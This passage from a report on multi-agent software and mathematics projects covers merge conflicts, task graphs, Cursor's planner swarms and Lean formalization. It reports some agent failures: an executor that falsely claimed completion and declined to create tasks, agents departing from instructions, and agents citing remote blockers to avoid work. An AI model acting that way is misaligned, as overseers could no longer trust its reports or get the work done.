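But the theorem doesn't determine which two of the three properties to choose while the network is working. Many agent groups have little reason to worry about network failures, because they keep their shared data in one place. Cursor, for example, ran each of its large groups on a single machine. kirancodes.me's *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* argues that impossibility theorems will still constrain agents however intelligent they become, but concedes in a footnote that agents writing software might not need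 to tolerate network failures.

The theorem also doesn't explain the stale reads described above, which occurred without any network failure. Even if a wiki always returns the latest version of a page, a reader who opened it ten minutes ago may be relying on an old one. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) uses CAP as an analogy for the choice between answering quickly and waiting until all agents share the same understanding. The theorem doesn't prove that agents face this choice, which arises because they take time to think and communicate.

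A different result, called FLP after Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, applies even when no messages are lost. If messages can take arbitrarily long and one participant may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the others will reach agreement. They may still agree, and systems commonly use time limits to get around the problem. kirancodes.me suggests giving agents a tool to check whether the others are still running, since even an imperfect crash detector can make agreement possible. This check could still miss an agent that is running but stuck on a command that never finishes.

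## Version control as the shared record of coding agents

Long before there were coding agents, programmers used version control to let many people change the same files. Version control software keeps every saved version of a project and can combine versions made separately. Git, the most widely used system, lets each agent change its own copy of the files and checks for conflicts only when the agent adds its work to the main version. This resembles optimistic concurrency control, but if the main version has changed in the meantime, Git tries to combine the two sets of changes instead of making the agent start again.

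The repository is also the group's record. An instance that starts with an empty context can read the code, its history and whatever reasons earlier agents wrote down.

### One cycle of work

In the shop, copy B's work on the nightly report would go through these steps:

1. B copies the repository. It can make a complete copy, called a clone, or a worktree, which is an extra working folder that shares the repository's history.
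2. B works on its own branch and commits as it goes. It can't see copy A's unfinished changes, and A can't see B's.
3. B runs the project's automated tests, which are small programs that run the code and check the results.
4. B fetches the current main version and merges it with its own. As *Merge-Bench* (2026) explains, the software compares both versions with their common ancestor, the base. If only one side has changed a passage, the software keeps that change. If both sides have changed it differently, the software reports a merge conflict.
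5. B tests the combined version and publishes it. If another agent has published in the meantime, Git refuses, and B returns to step 4.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends both rounds of tests because the second covers a combination no agent has run before.

Agents that share a working folder can interfere with each other's commits. Git prepares each commit in a list called the index, and each working folder has one. In *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents*, Mikhalev (2026) had two processes share an index. With a 200-millisecond pause, all 333 commits included the other process's file, and four files disappeared in 2,000 tries. Neither problem occurred when each process had its own worktree.

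Giving each agent a separate copy of the code works better than having agents share a folder and telling them to keep out of each other's way. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, compared the two setups with teams running Claude Sonnet 4.5. A manager agent assigned the work in both, and in the shared folder it also gave the agents different files and warned them not to interfere with each other. The table shows the scores in percent.

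| Task | One agent | Team in a shared folder | Team with separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing research papers | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Writing Python libraries | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

The two teams took similar numbers of steps, so the separate copies probably account for most of the difference between them. But the teams weren't faster than a single agent. On the Python libraries, four agents with separate copies took more than twice as long as one agent, partly because they merged and tested changes one at a time. Like a lock, this step limits how quickly a team can publish changes, however many agents it has. If the tests take ten minutes and the project tests every merge separately, it can publish at most six changes an hour.

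### Why conflicts come later

Separate copies postpone conflicts without removing them. In the shop, A's and B's changes are incompatible as soon as A renames the column, but neither agent can find out until the merge, after each has worked for an hour. *Claim Plane* (2026) therefore proposes that agents declare what they intend to change before they write anything, so that software can refuse incompatible plans.

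*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) measured how often the postponed conflicts occur by merging pairs of pull requests that coding agents had open at the same time in public projects. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of the 601 pairs from the same coding tool and 41.7% of the 115 pairs from different tools. In 27% of the individual conflicts, one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted, and in 15% both had created the same file with different contents.

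The data ends in July 2025, so current models may do better. But the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of branches. Ten open branches make 45 pairs, and at a rate of 19.8% about nine of them would conflict. A hundred branches make 4,950 pairs and about 980 conflicts.

These are only the conflicts Git can detect. Xu and colleagues distinguish them from build conflicts, where the merged code no longer compiles, and semantic conflicts, where it runs but does the wrong thing. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of a semantic conflict. One agent speeds up a price service by caching prices, and changes the existing update function to clear the old copy. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works alone, and Git merges them without a warning. But after a bulk update lowers a price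 from 100 to 80, the service still returns the cached price of 100.

Xia and colleagues then built tasks around 12 functions from Django, a widely used framework for websites. A scripted change altered how a function had to be called, while an agent that couldn't see the change wrote code that used the function. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent first received a short, accurate description of the finished change, 82% of the runs succeeded.

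In the same study, agents redid 417 pairs of real pull requests that Django's developers had already accepted, and only one of 834 runs failed because the two changes were combined. The developers had probably made the changes compatible during review, so this rate is likely too low for unreviewed work. The 97% figure doesn't represent everyday work either, because the researchers designed those tasks to clash.

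### Tests as a common standard

A test produces the same result for every agent, whatever is in the agent's context. In the shop, a test that checked the finished report's layout would have stopped A from publishing a report with a new layout, even if A didn't know about the finance department's spreadsheet. Tests can therefore enforce a requirement that some agents don't know about, which neither a common prompt nor a shared memory store can do.

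Mathematical proofs can be tested especially strictly because a computer can verify every step. Each agent in Martin's team of 1,000 had its own branch and submitted its proofs to a shared main branch, where a grader checked them in Lean, a language built for such verification. The smaller team that produced the first proof had also kept each statement in a separate file that compiled independently, so its agents could work in parallel without editing the same text.

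Some older programs come with thousands of tests, which makes them good candidates for groups of agents to rebuild. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calls such test suites the "cheat code" for building a web browser. Chacon, writing for the company GitButler, had agents rebuild Git using more than 42,000 existing tests. He took the idea from Carlini's C compiler, which was built by agents that had a common standard but no orchestrator.

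### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In an experiment published in February 2026, Carlini asked 16 agents running Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch. A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions for a processor, and this one had to be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents had no internet access, and each worked in a sealed-off environment with its own copy of the repository. When an agent finished a task, it merged the others' changes, published its own and ended its session. The harness then started a new session.

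No agent assigned tasks or kept an overall plan. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the slower agent's claim, and that agent chose another task. Agents mostly picked whatever seemed the obvious next problem. Carlini reports that merge conflicts were frequent but that the agents could resolve them.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their 100,000-line compiler could build a working Linux for three families of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. It still relied on GCC, an established free compiler, for one early stage of starting Linux on PCs, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimizations turned off.

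Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback they gave. Running all of them took too long, so agents could run a sample of 1% or 10%. Each agent always got the same sample, which let it notice when it had broken something. Samples differed between agents, so the group covered all the tests. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added continuous integration, which tests new commits automatically, and enforced the results more strictly.

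The agents also used the tests to divide up the work. While many tests were failing, each agent could pick one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as the database Redis. This arrangement failed with the Linux kernel because compiling it was one huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Claiming tasks can't have helped much when there was only one to claim, and copies of one model looking at the same failure had little reason to try different things.

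Carlini split the task again by using GCC for comparison. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share correctly. If the kernel failed, the agent could move some of those files over to GCC and try again until it found the file responsible.

Suppose the kernel had 1,000 files and the agents' compiler miscompiled 20 of them. An agent that used it on 50 random files would get one bad file on average, and two agents would have a bad file in common only about 5% of the time. An agent could find a single bad file among its 50 in about six rounds by halving the selection each time. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs took a further search.

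This remedy depended on having a correct compiler to compare with, which nobody has for a new kind of program. Carlini also didn't run a single agent on the same project, so the benefit of using 16 is unknown. The agents shared a repository but didn't always know what was in it. They rewrote existing functions so often that Carlini gave one agent the job of merging the duplicates.

### Cursor's old and new swarms

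In a July 2026 experiment with SQLite, Cursor gave the old and new versions of its agent system, which it calls swarms, only SQLite's 835-page manual, without the original code or internet access. Cursor graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers, a test suite the agents didn't know existed. In both swarms, planner agents divided the work and worker agents carried it out.

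Cursor tried four combinations of models. The new swarm scored higher after four hours with every combination, and all four of its runs later reached 100%. The old swarm did worst at keeping in step when Grok 4.5 filled both roles, and Cursor paused that run before the two-hour mark. Lin compares it in detail with the new swarm's run on the same model:

| Grok 4.5 | Old swarm, just under two hours | New swarm, four hours |
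|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program | 54 | 9 |
| Test score | Paused | 80% |

The old swarm's program had 54 packages, each roughly one major component. Three of them were for SQL, the language of database queries, because planners unaware of each other had built the same thing in different ways. This is split-brain in the design of a program, and merging doesn't reveal it because the versions are in different files.

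Conflicts per commit fell much less than total conflicts, because the new run made far fewer commits. The old run made 68,000 in about two hours, while the new run made only about 1,000 in the same time. The main improvement was that the new swarm didn't produce tens of thousands of changes that other agents then had to reconcile or undo.

This kind of waste doesn't always show in final scores. With Fable 5 as the planner, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. With Opus 4.8 as the planner, the old swarm reached 97% with 19,013 lines, while the new one reached 100% with 4,645.

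Cursor also replaced Git with its own version control system. Its earlier browser project, which ran about 2,000 agents at its peak according to an interview with Willison, managed about 1,000 commits an hour on Git. Lin blames Git's locks, which suit a single developer better than hundreds of agents. The new system peaks at about 1,000 commits a second. But the new Grok run averaged only about one commit every seven seconds, so speed probably doesn't explain the run's success. Control over the system may have mattered more, because every change passes through it and Cursor could build in some of its remedies. The software company Zed is also moving beyond Git's separate commits. Its *Software Is Made Between Commits* describes DeltaDB, which tracks code together with the conversations that produced it.

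### Remedies for five kinds of collision

Cursor dealt with split-brain mainly through its instructions to planners. A planner has to make design decisions itself instead of leaving them to the agents below it, and divide the work so that no two agents decide the same question. If two parts of a database both need to store dates, for example, the planner should choose the format before assigning either part.

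Even planners that know about each other can keep reversing each other's changes. Merging can't settle this, because software that combines text can't choose between two designs. Cursor uses its shared design documents to resolve these conflicts. If one planner records that dates are numbers and another that they are text, an agent reconciles the two documents, and compiler-checked references carry the decision to the dependent code. The compiler check makes the documents harder to ignore than an ordinary note in a shared memory store.

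When two workers' changes conflict, each worker would have to stop and learn the context of the other's change to merge them well. Lin found that workers instead tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. In the new swarm, a neutral third agent resolves the conflict. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that the browser swarm also had an agent for resolving conflicts, but that agent caused more delays than it prevented. The new agent may work better because it has fewer conflicts to resolve.

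Oversized files were another source of conflicts. Many agents each added a little code to the same files, and nobody was responsible for keeping them small. Git compares files line by line, so it can report a conflict even when two changes are compatible. *MergirafSemi* (2026) gives the example of two programmers who add unrelated functions at the same place in a file. Cursor lets workers flag an oversized file, then blocks new commits while another agent splits it. Agents have to wait during the split, but their changes are less likely to conflict afterwards.

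The last problem was that agents avoided changing the core of the program even when it needed changing. Lin thinks they learned this habit from working on existing code with human supervision. Cursor now lets an agent change core code outside its own task, even if this breaks other code, as long as it leaves a comment explaining why. For example, if an agent adds a required input to a central function, every piece of code that calls the function the old way stops compiling. The agents responsible for that code see the error, find the comment and update their code.

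Licensed breakage turns a stale assumption into a visible error, so no agent has to guess which others need to know about a change. But it works only for mistakes a compiler can catch. Xia and colleagues' price service, for example, would compile and still return the wrong price.

As with the Field Guide, Cursor reports no run that isolates any one of these remedies.

### Eighty agents and a bad game

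Anthropic's game-building experiment, published in August 2026, had a goal that is harder to test automatically: a text-based fantasy game with an open world that people could play in a web browser. Each of the 10 to 80 agents in a group had its own virtual computer, and the group shared a forum and a repository. Anthropic tried three kinds of prompt:

- The basic prompt told the agents to form teams and work together.
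- The second prescribed the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing.
- The third made one agent CEO and told the others to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference, and none led to a good game. The games ran at speeds people couldn't follow and had baffling interfaces. Anthropic attributes this to models' poor taste in games and their need for human direction.

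The groups did differ in how they used the repository. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that agents merged, and a quantity it calls code sharing. If p is the proportion of a file that an agent wrote, its code sharing across all its files is

S = Σp(1 − p) / Σp

An agent that wrote all of every file it worked on scores 0. One that wrote half of each of two files scores 0.5, and one that wrote a tenth of each of ten files scores 0.9. The measure gives little weight to small repairs. An agent that wrote all of one file and 5% of each of four others scores only 0.16, even though four of its five files were mostly written by others.

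Only the Sonnet 5 groups combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, while agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files. The merged share fell as groups grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Carlini's 16 agents also ran on Opus 4.6, yet they handled frequent conflicts without much trouble. His group was smaller than most of these, had tests that could show whether a merge had worked, and followed a routine in which merging was part of finishing a task. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered most.

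Agents that keep to separate files can merge most of their changes whether or not the work fits together, because Git reports a conflict only when two changes affect the same text or file. If 80 agents each built a game in their own folder, they could merge every pull request without having made a game together.

Keeping agents' work separate is often sensible. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 developers who ran several agents at once deliberately divided the work so that the agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One developer found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have. Separation works for independent tasks, but the parts of a game depend on each other. The combat code, for instance, has to read the player's inventory in the format that another agent's code uses to store it.

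*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap between merging and working together by giving pairs of agents different features to add to the same program and letting them exchange messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts for most of the models but did not significantly raise the success rate. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others. But agents could agree on exactly which lines each would edit and never discuss what values their code should use. The paper calls agreement about lines spatial and agreement about values semantic.

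Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Those models are now old, and newer ones clearly merge more of their work. But a merge rate measures only spatial agreement, so we can't tell from Anthropic's results whether semantic agreement has improved as much. Xia and colleagues' method would be more informative, because it tests every change alone and then in combination, and counts the failures that appear only in the combined test.

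## Task trackers and dependency graphs

A repository records the work a group has finished. An agent choosing a task also needs to know what remains, which tasks other agents have taken and which have to wait. A task tracker is a shared list with this information. Each entry describes one task and gives its status, the agent that has claimed it and its prerequisites. Together, the prerequisites form a dependency graph, which shows what agents must finish before they can start each task.

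Agents don't reliably work out this order for themselves. In the experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, teams that chose their own tasks often failed tests, partly because agents started tasks too early.

### Finding a ready task

A task is ready if it is open, nobody has claimed it and all its prerequisites are done. An agent, or the harness acting for it, repeats four steps:

1. Set aside every task that is finished or claimed.
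2. Set aside every task with an unfinished prerequisite.
3. Claim one of the remaining tasks.
4. Do the work, mark the task as done and return to step 1.

The graph must not contain a loop, because tasks in a loop would wait for each other forever. Suppose the shop divides the work on its nightly report like this:

| Task | Prerequisites |
|---|---|
| 1. Find every program that uses the column `cust` | None |
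| 2. Write a test for the report's layout | None |
| 3. Rename the column | 1 |
| 4. Fetch all customers at once | 3 |
| 5. Store the previous day's totals | None |
| 6. Test and time the whole report | 2, 4, 5 |

If each task takes an hour, copies A and B could proceed as follows:

| Hour | Ready tasks | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Idle |
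| 4 | 6 | 6 | Idle |

The two copies finish in four hours, and adding a third would not shorten this, because tasks 1, 3, 4 and 6 must be done in order. In general, if one agent would need time W for all the tasks, and the longest chain of dependent tasks takes time L, then n agents need at least the larger of W/n and L.

The choice among ready tasks also matters. If A and B had started with tasks 2 and 5, the long chain would have begun an hour later and the job would have taken five hours.

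Real graphs can be much deeper. FormaTheoria, a system from Tsinghua University, formalizes published mathematics, which means translating it into a form that a computer can check. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that one of its proofs has 30,298 statements, 186,187 dependencies and a longest chain of 458. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for its prerequisites, even unlimited agents could work only about 66 times as fast as one. Running independent tasks in parallel made the system only 4.2 times as fast, partly because it makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time.

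### Double claims, dead claims and duplicates

Two agents may read the list at the same moment and choose the same task, so the tracker must ensure that only one of them can claim it. Carlini's compiler agents relied on Git to reject the slower claim. *Choir* (Qi and Weber, 2026) describes a system in which strangers' agents formalize mathematics together through GitHub. An agent claims a task by commenting on it, and the earliest comment wins.

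When an agent crashes, its claim remains, and every task that depends on the claimed one has to wait. In Choir, a claim expires after a day of inactivity. An agent that needs longer can renew its claim by editing the comment, and one that gives up can release the task. As with locks, the time limit is a compromise. If copy A crashed during task 1, a one-day limit would delay the shop's four-hour job by most of a day, but with a limit of a few minutes, an agent that was slow but still working could lose its task.

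Having several agents attempt the same task can be worthwhile. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) had several agents work on each task in parallel and kept the first result that passed every check. After four hours, runs with three or five agents per task had completed about 62% to 68% of the 39 target statements in one textbook, compared with 44% for runs with one. At smaller budgets, the runs with several agents per task also completed more for the same number of tokens, possibly because finishing the easy tasks early let agents start the later ones sooner.

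Claiming a task can't prevent duplication when the same job is on the list under two descriptions. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), agents working on different chapters of a combinatorics textbook defined the same type of data three times. An attempt to replace these with a shared definition briefly raised the number to four. Two files then switched to the shared definition, but the third had 8,000 lines of code that depended on its own definition, so agents proved that the two were equivalent and kept both.

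### Beads and Gas Town

Human programmers have long used issue trackers, and some people have now built versions for agents. The programmer Steve Yegge released one called Beads in October 2025. In *Introducing Beads*, Yegge (2025) recalls that the idea came from about fifteen minutes of design discussion with Claude. The *Beads* documentation presents it as a replacement for "messy markdown plans", the text files in which agents otherwise keep their to-do lists. Beads stores the dependencies between tasks as a graph, which lets software find the tasks that are ready to start more easily than it could from a prose plan. It also labels tasks with short codes instead of consecutive numbers, so agents working in separate copies of a project are unlikely to give two tasks the same label.

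To introduce agents to Beads, a user adds one line to AGENTS.md telling them to use it. Yegge, quoted in Willison (2026), says that whenever agents tried a command that didn't exist, he added it, until nearly every guess worked. This is a sensible way to design for copies of one model, since a command that one copy guesses is likely to occur to others. Beads had more than 100 subcommands by January 2026.

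Yegge's next project, Gas Town, was a system for running many coding agents. He writes in *Welcome to Gas City* (2026) that by May 2026 he had moved all his work to another system, Gas City. In August, Willison quoted Yegge as saying that Gas Town was meant for general use, but that he had only ever used it to build itself. Yegge mainly blames the model Opus 4.7, which he says always proposed "just two more things" to do to Gas Town before starting real work.

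This is one user's account, without measurements, but Gloeckle and colleagues saw something similar. Against instructions, their agents set out to prove theorems that the textbook only mentioned in passing. When an agent stated such a theorem without a proof, others treated the missing proof as a task and opened more issues about it, so even a well-ordered tracker can contain tasks that nobody needs.

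### Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem began without a suitable task tracker. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London launched a community effort to formalize the theorem in 2024, and mathematicians expected the work to take years.

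The first attempts by Claude agents failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, adds that they duplicated work. Their work from these attempts still made up about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate code.

The project then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, had built with colleagues at Columbia and elsewhere. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain that its central design decision was to store each theorem's statement separately from its proofs:

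1. An agent posts a statement in Lean, with a description in ordinary language that other agents can search. Nobody can edit the statement afterwards.
2. An agent submits a proof. It may use any other statement on the platform, including those that nobody has proved yet.
3. The platform checks that the proof establishes exactly the posted statement, assuming the statements it uses.
4. Any unproved statement it uses is an open task. When agents have proved all of them, the platform automatically marks the original theorem as proved.

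In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent proves a theorem about high-dimensional cubes from three main lemmas and a small supporting result. Another agent can prove one of the lemmas without downloading or compiling the main theorem.

This relaxes the usual rule for when a task is ready. In the shop, copy B can't test its new query until the column has been renamed. On Prove2Me, an agent can prove a theorem before anyone has proved its lemmas, because it needs only their exact wording. Agents can work on many levels of a long chain at once, but someone first has to work out what the lemmas should be.

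The successful run described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* began on August 7, 2026, with dozens of agents. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasional comments about priorities. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. Before working on a statement, they usually had other agents check whether it was true, which caught several false ones early.

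News of finished work spread quickly. At about 9:40 on the fifth evening, the platform marked an important theorem of the mathematician Barry Mazur as proved. About three minutes later, three agents noticed within 25 seconds of one another. The agents were much worse at estimating effort. In their shared plan that morning, they had estimated one to three weeks for the rest of the proof. The day before, an agent had found that a lemma labelled as a few days' work depended on a result estimated to take months. Such errors make it hard to know which chain of tasks is the longest.

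The agents finished on August 17, after 11 days, having proved about 30,300 theorems. The final proof used roughly 29,500 of them and was 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library it built on.

Prove2Me clearly suited the job, but the result can't be credited to the graph alone. The platform also made compilation faster and let agents search for existing results, and the run used a new harness. Anthropic does not report a run that changed only one of these. DAPLab concludes that agents' environments "matter as much as the models themselves", but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that, especially one reported by the platform's own makers. Chen and colleagues are more careful about their earlier projects, acknowledging that these can't separate the effect of the platform from that of better models.

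### A blueprint and a folder of issues

Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, took on the even longer proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original, in some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days.

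These agents started with a detailed plan. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, contains the initial blueprint, which draws on 139 papers and books and has 108 milestones. The project also had about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

A plan based on published work can inherit mistakes from that work. Axiom resolved 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网, a key step in a 1986 proof was false. The project found another route with the help of two specialists and proved a new theorem to complete it. The Unbalanced Group Theorem stayed in the plan, but its prerequisites changed. Without computer checking, the project would probably have treated the false step as finished, because it had been in print for forty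 years.

Gloeckle and colleagues' textbook project at Meta used a much simpler tracker, a folder of short text files that each described an issue.

| Project | Time | Agents | Lines of Lean | Source of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Dozens | 13 million | Graph of statements, extended by agents |
| Finite simple groups | 24 days | Dozens | 43.1 million | Blueprint with 108 milestones |
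| Combinatorics textbook | 7 days | 30,000 short runs | 130,000 | Unproved theorems and a folder of issues |

The textbook agents proved all 340 of their targets, so a group can finish a large project without a dependency graph. But 4,668 of their runs ended with the agent reporting that other unfinished work blocked its task. Those runs used about 8 billion tokens, a tenth of the total. The agents often wrote dependencies into the issues without being asked, but the harness ignored them and put blocked tasks back in the queue. Gloeckle and colleagues conclude that a graph would have made the project more efficient.

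Stricter record-keeping could also backfire. When agents had to document what was blocking them, some became "LLM bureaucrats" that explained why a distant issue prevented their work and left it for others.

Rammal and colleagues, who include many of the same researchers, built the graph into their next system. An orchestrator draws it up from the textbook and revises it as the work proceeds. In one comparison, the full system completed 77% of a book's targets with 600 million tokens, while a version that kept its original graph completed 64%. The fixed-graph version was ahead for roughly the first 100 million tokens, then got stuck on the difficult targets. The final gap is about five theorems from one book, but it fits what happened at Axiom, where the plan also had to change when problems with it emerged during the work.

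### What a proof checker adds

Mathematics suits this method because other agents can use a theorem from its statement alone, without knowing how long the proof is or which technique it uses. In software, the way a task is done can also affect other agents. Two versions of the shop's customer query could return the same data, but one might slow down the database for everybody else.

Prove2Me's fixed statements also prevent one kind of stale read, because the wording of a statement an agent read hours ago can't have changed. If a statement turns out to be false, an agent can submit a disproof, and the group posts a corrected version under a new name. This happened in the project on high-dimensional cubes, where an agent had left out a boundary condition.

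Lean checks every proof, so "done" means the same thing for every agent. This is partly why Choir can accept work from strangers. Its software rebuilds each submission and rejects it if the agent has added an assumption or changed the published statement.

But Lean can't determine whether a statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. Errors in definitions are especially damaging because they can undermine every theorem that depends on them. Rammal and colleagues found agents replacing a difficult concept with an oversimplified one. Prove2Me therefore requires people to check a project's goal, definitions and milestones. To help them, an agent that hasn't seen the original text translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics. For the Fermat proof, a separate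 program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib.

Most tasks outside mathematics have no such checker, so "done" means only that an agent or a reviewer thinks the task is finished correctly. A dependency graph can make mistakes worse, because marking a flawed task as done releases the tasks that depend on it. Suppose that 1% of finished tasks, independently, contain a serious error that nobody notices later. A chain of 20 tasks would then have an 82% chance of containing no serious errors, and a chain of 458, like the longest one in FormaTheoria's proof, would have a 1% chance.

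Tests can fill part of the gap. Once the shop has its layout test, the tracker could block any change to the report from being marked as done until the test passes. But the test covers only the layout, and a goal like the one Anthropic gave its game-building groups is hard to test at all.

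## Orchestrators and hierarchies of planners

A dependency graph shows which tasks are ready, but someone has to define the tasks and revise them when the work turns up something new. In many groups, the orchestrator does this. According to Anthropic, this arrangement suits current models partly because agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, which take a well-defined request and return a well-defined result. They struggle when the other agents are long-lived peers with their own goals and nobody is clearly in charge.

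Naming one agent CEO made little difference in Anthropic's game-building experiment, so the benefit of an orchestrator has to come from what it does in each round of work.

### One round of orchestration

Suppose the shop puts an orchestrator in charge of speeding up its nightly report, with copies A and B as workers. One round could go like this:

1. The orchestrator divides the goal. It looks through the code, sees that most of the time goes on searching the database and fetching customers, and makes each of these a task.
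2. It writes each worker a brief that contains everything the worker needs to know.
3. The workers do their tasks and report. A has sped up the search and renamed the column to `customer_id`. B has written a query that uses `cust`, and adds that the finance department's spreadsheet breaks if the layout changes.
4. The orchestrator compares the reports and resolves contradictions. Both reports are accurate, because each describes the worker's own copy of the project, but the changes don't work together. Only the orchestrator has both facts in its context. It decides to keep the new name.
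5. It replans. It adds a task to correct the name in B's query, and bans layout changes in every later brief.

This works only if the workers mention the column name and the spreadsheet. Cursor's workers finish each task by writing a handoff, which according to Lin covers what the worker did, its concerns and findings, and any departures from the plan. The planner that requested the task receives the handoff as a new message, even if it had already finished planning, and can respond with more tasks.

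Contradictions are harder to resolve when one of the reports is wrong. Cursor's newer system adds reviewers that see different parts of the evidence. In trials, Lin gave them the worker's full transcript, only its output, or only the code, and ran some on different models. No one kind of reviewer caught everything, but reviewers that made different mistakes worked well together. A reviewer that sees only the code can't be misled by an inaccurate handoff, though it may not understand why the worker made an odd choice.

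### Cursor's fixed plan and overloaded executor

Cursor tried several agent setups while building its web browser. At first, a single agent wrote a detailed plan and tried to carry it out, while Lin repeatedly told it to keep going. It lost track of what it was doing and often declared success far too early. Lin then had an agent turn the plan into a dependency graph and started other agents on the tasks by hand. They got more done, but the results were hardly better, because the agents couldn't communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole.

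Cursor's next design had equal agents coordinate through a shared file. When that failed, Cursor introduced four roles. A planner set out the approach and what the group had to deliver. An executor was solely responsible for completing the plan and gave tasks to workers. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether to run another cycle.

This solved many of the coordination problems, since one agent was responsible for the whole result and each worker could concentrate on its task. But the executor had to wait for the slowest worker. If 99 workers took ten minutes and one took an hour, the 99 would be idle for fifty minutes. The plan was also hard to change before the next cycle, so agents that had started on an unhelpful approach continued with it.

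Cursor then removed the planner and let the executor plan as it went. The executor no longer had to wait for every worker or follow another agent's fixed plan. To stop agents from drifting, Cursor had them rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, summarize their context when it filled up, and question their assumptions. It also removed the judge, because agents had become reasonably good at finishing what they were told to do.

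The new executor went to sleep at random, stopped running agents and did the work itself. It also refused to create more than a few narrow tasks, and claimed to have finished when it hadn't. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs: planning, exploring the code, doing research, assigning tasks, checking on workers, reviewing, editing, merging, and deciding whether the project was complete. An orchestrator can therefore have too many duties well before it runs out of room for reports.

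### Recursive planners

In the design Cursor settled on, a root planner is responsible for the user's entire request. It studies the state of the project and issues tasks, but it writes no code and doesn't know which workers will pick up the tasks. When it finds that part of the project can be divided further, it gives that part to a subplanner, which can create its own subplanners. Each worker does one task in its own copy of the repository, communicates with no other worker, and sends one handoff to the planner that requested the task.

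Lin suspects that the design scales mainly because it saves context, and less because agents work in parallel. A single agent on a large project has to remember the overall goal, its place in the plan and the details of the current step at once. Cursor's system keeps details of the code out of the planners' contexts and the plan out of the workers'. Lin says this helps even on moderately sized tasks, and compares the result to the tiers that the economist Ronald Coase's theory predicts in firms. The explanation is plausible, but Cursor hasn't separated the two effects, for example by running planners with only one worker at a time.

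Cursor's system originally included an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all work and merged it. The integrator soon delayed the hundreds of workers, and changing its prompt didn't solve the problem, so Cursor removed it and let workers merge their own changes. The system later peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. At that rate, an integrator handling commits one by one would have had 3.6 seconds for each, barely enough to read a small change.

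Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, one typo could halt the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Once Cursor allowed some errors, the error rate stayed small and roughly constant. Lin suggests keeping a separate release branch, where an agent fixes the remaining errors.

The system ran for a week without human intervention and made about 10 million tool calls. A tree of planners can thus keep hundreds of agents busy, but that doesn't mean they are well coordinated. Lin's claim that the design scales linearly is about the number of tokens the agents process. When the old swarm later tried to rebuild SQLite, its planners duplicated each other's components even though the tree gave each planner its own area. Planners in different branches learn of each other's decisions only through a common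 superior or a shared record.

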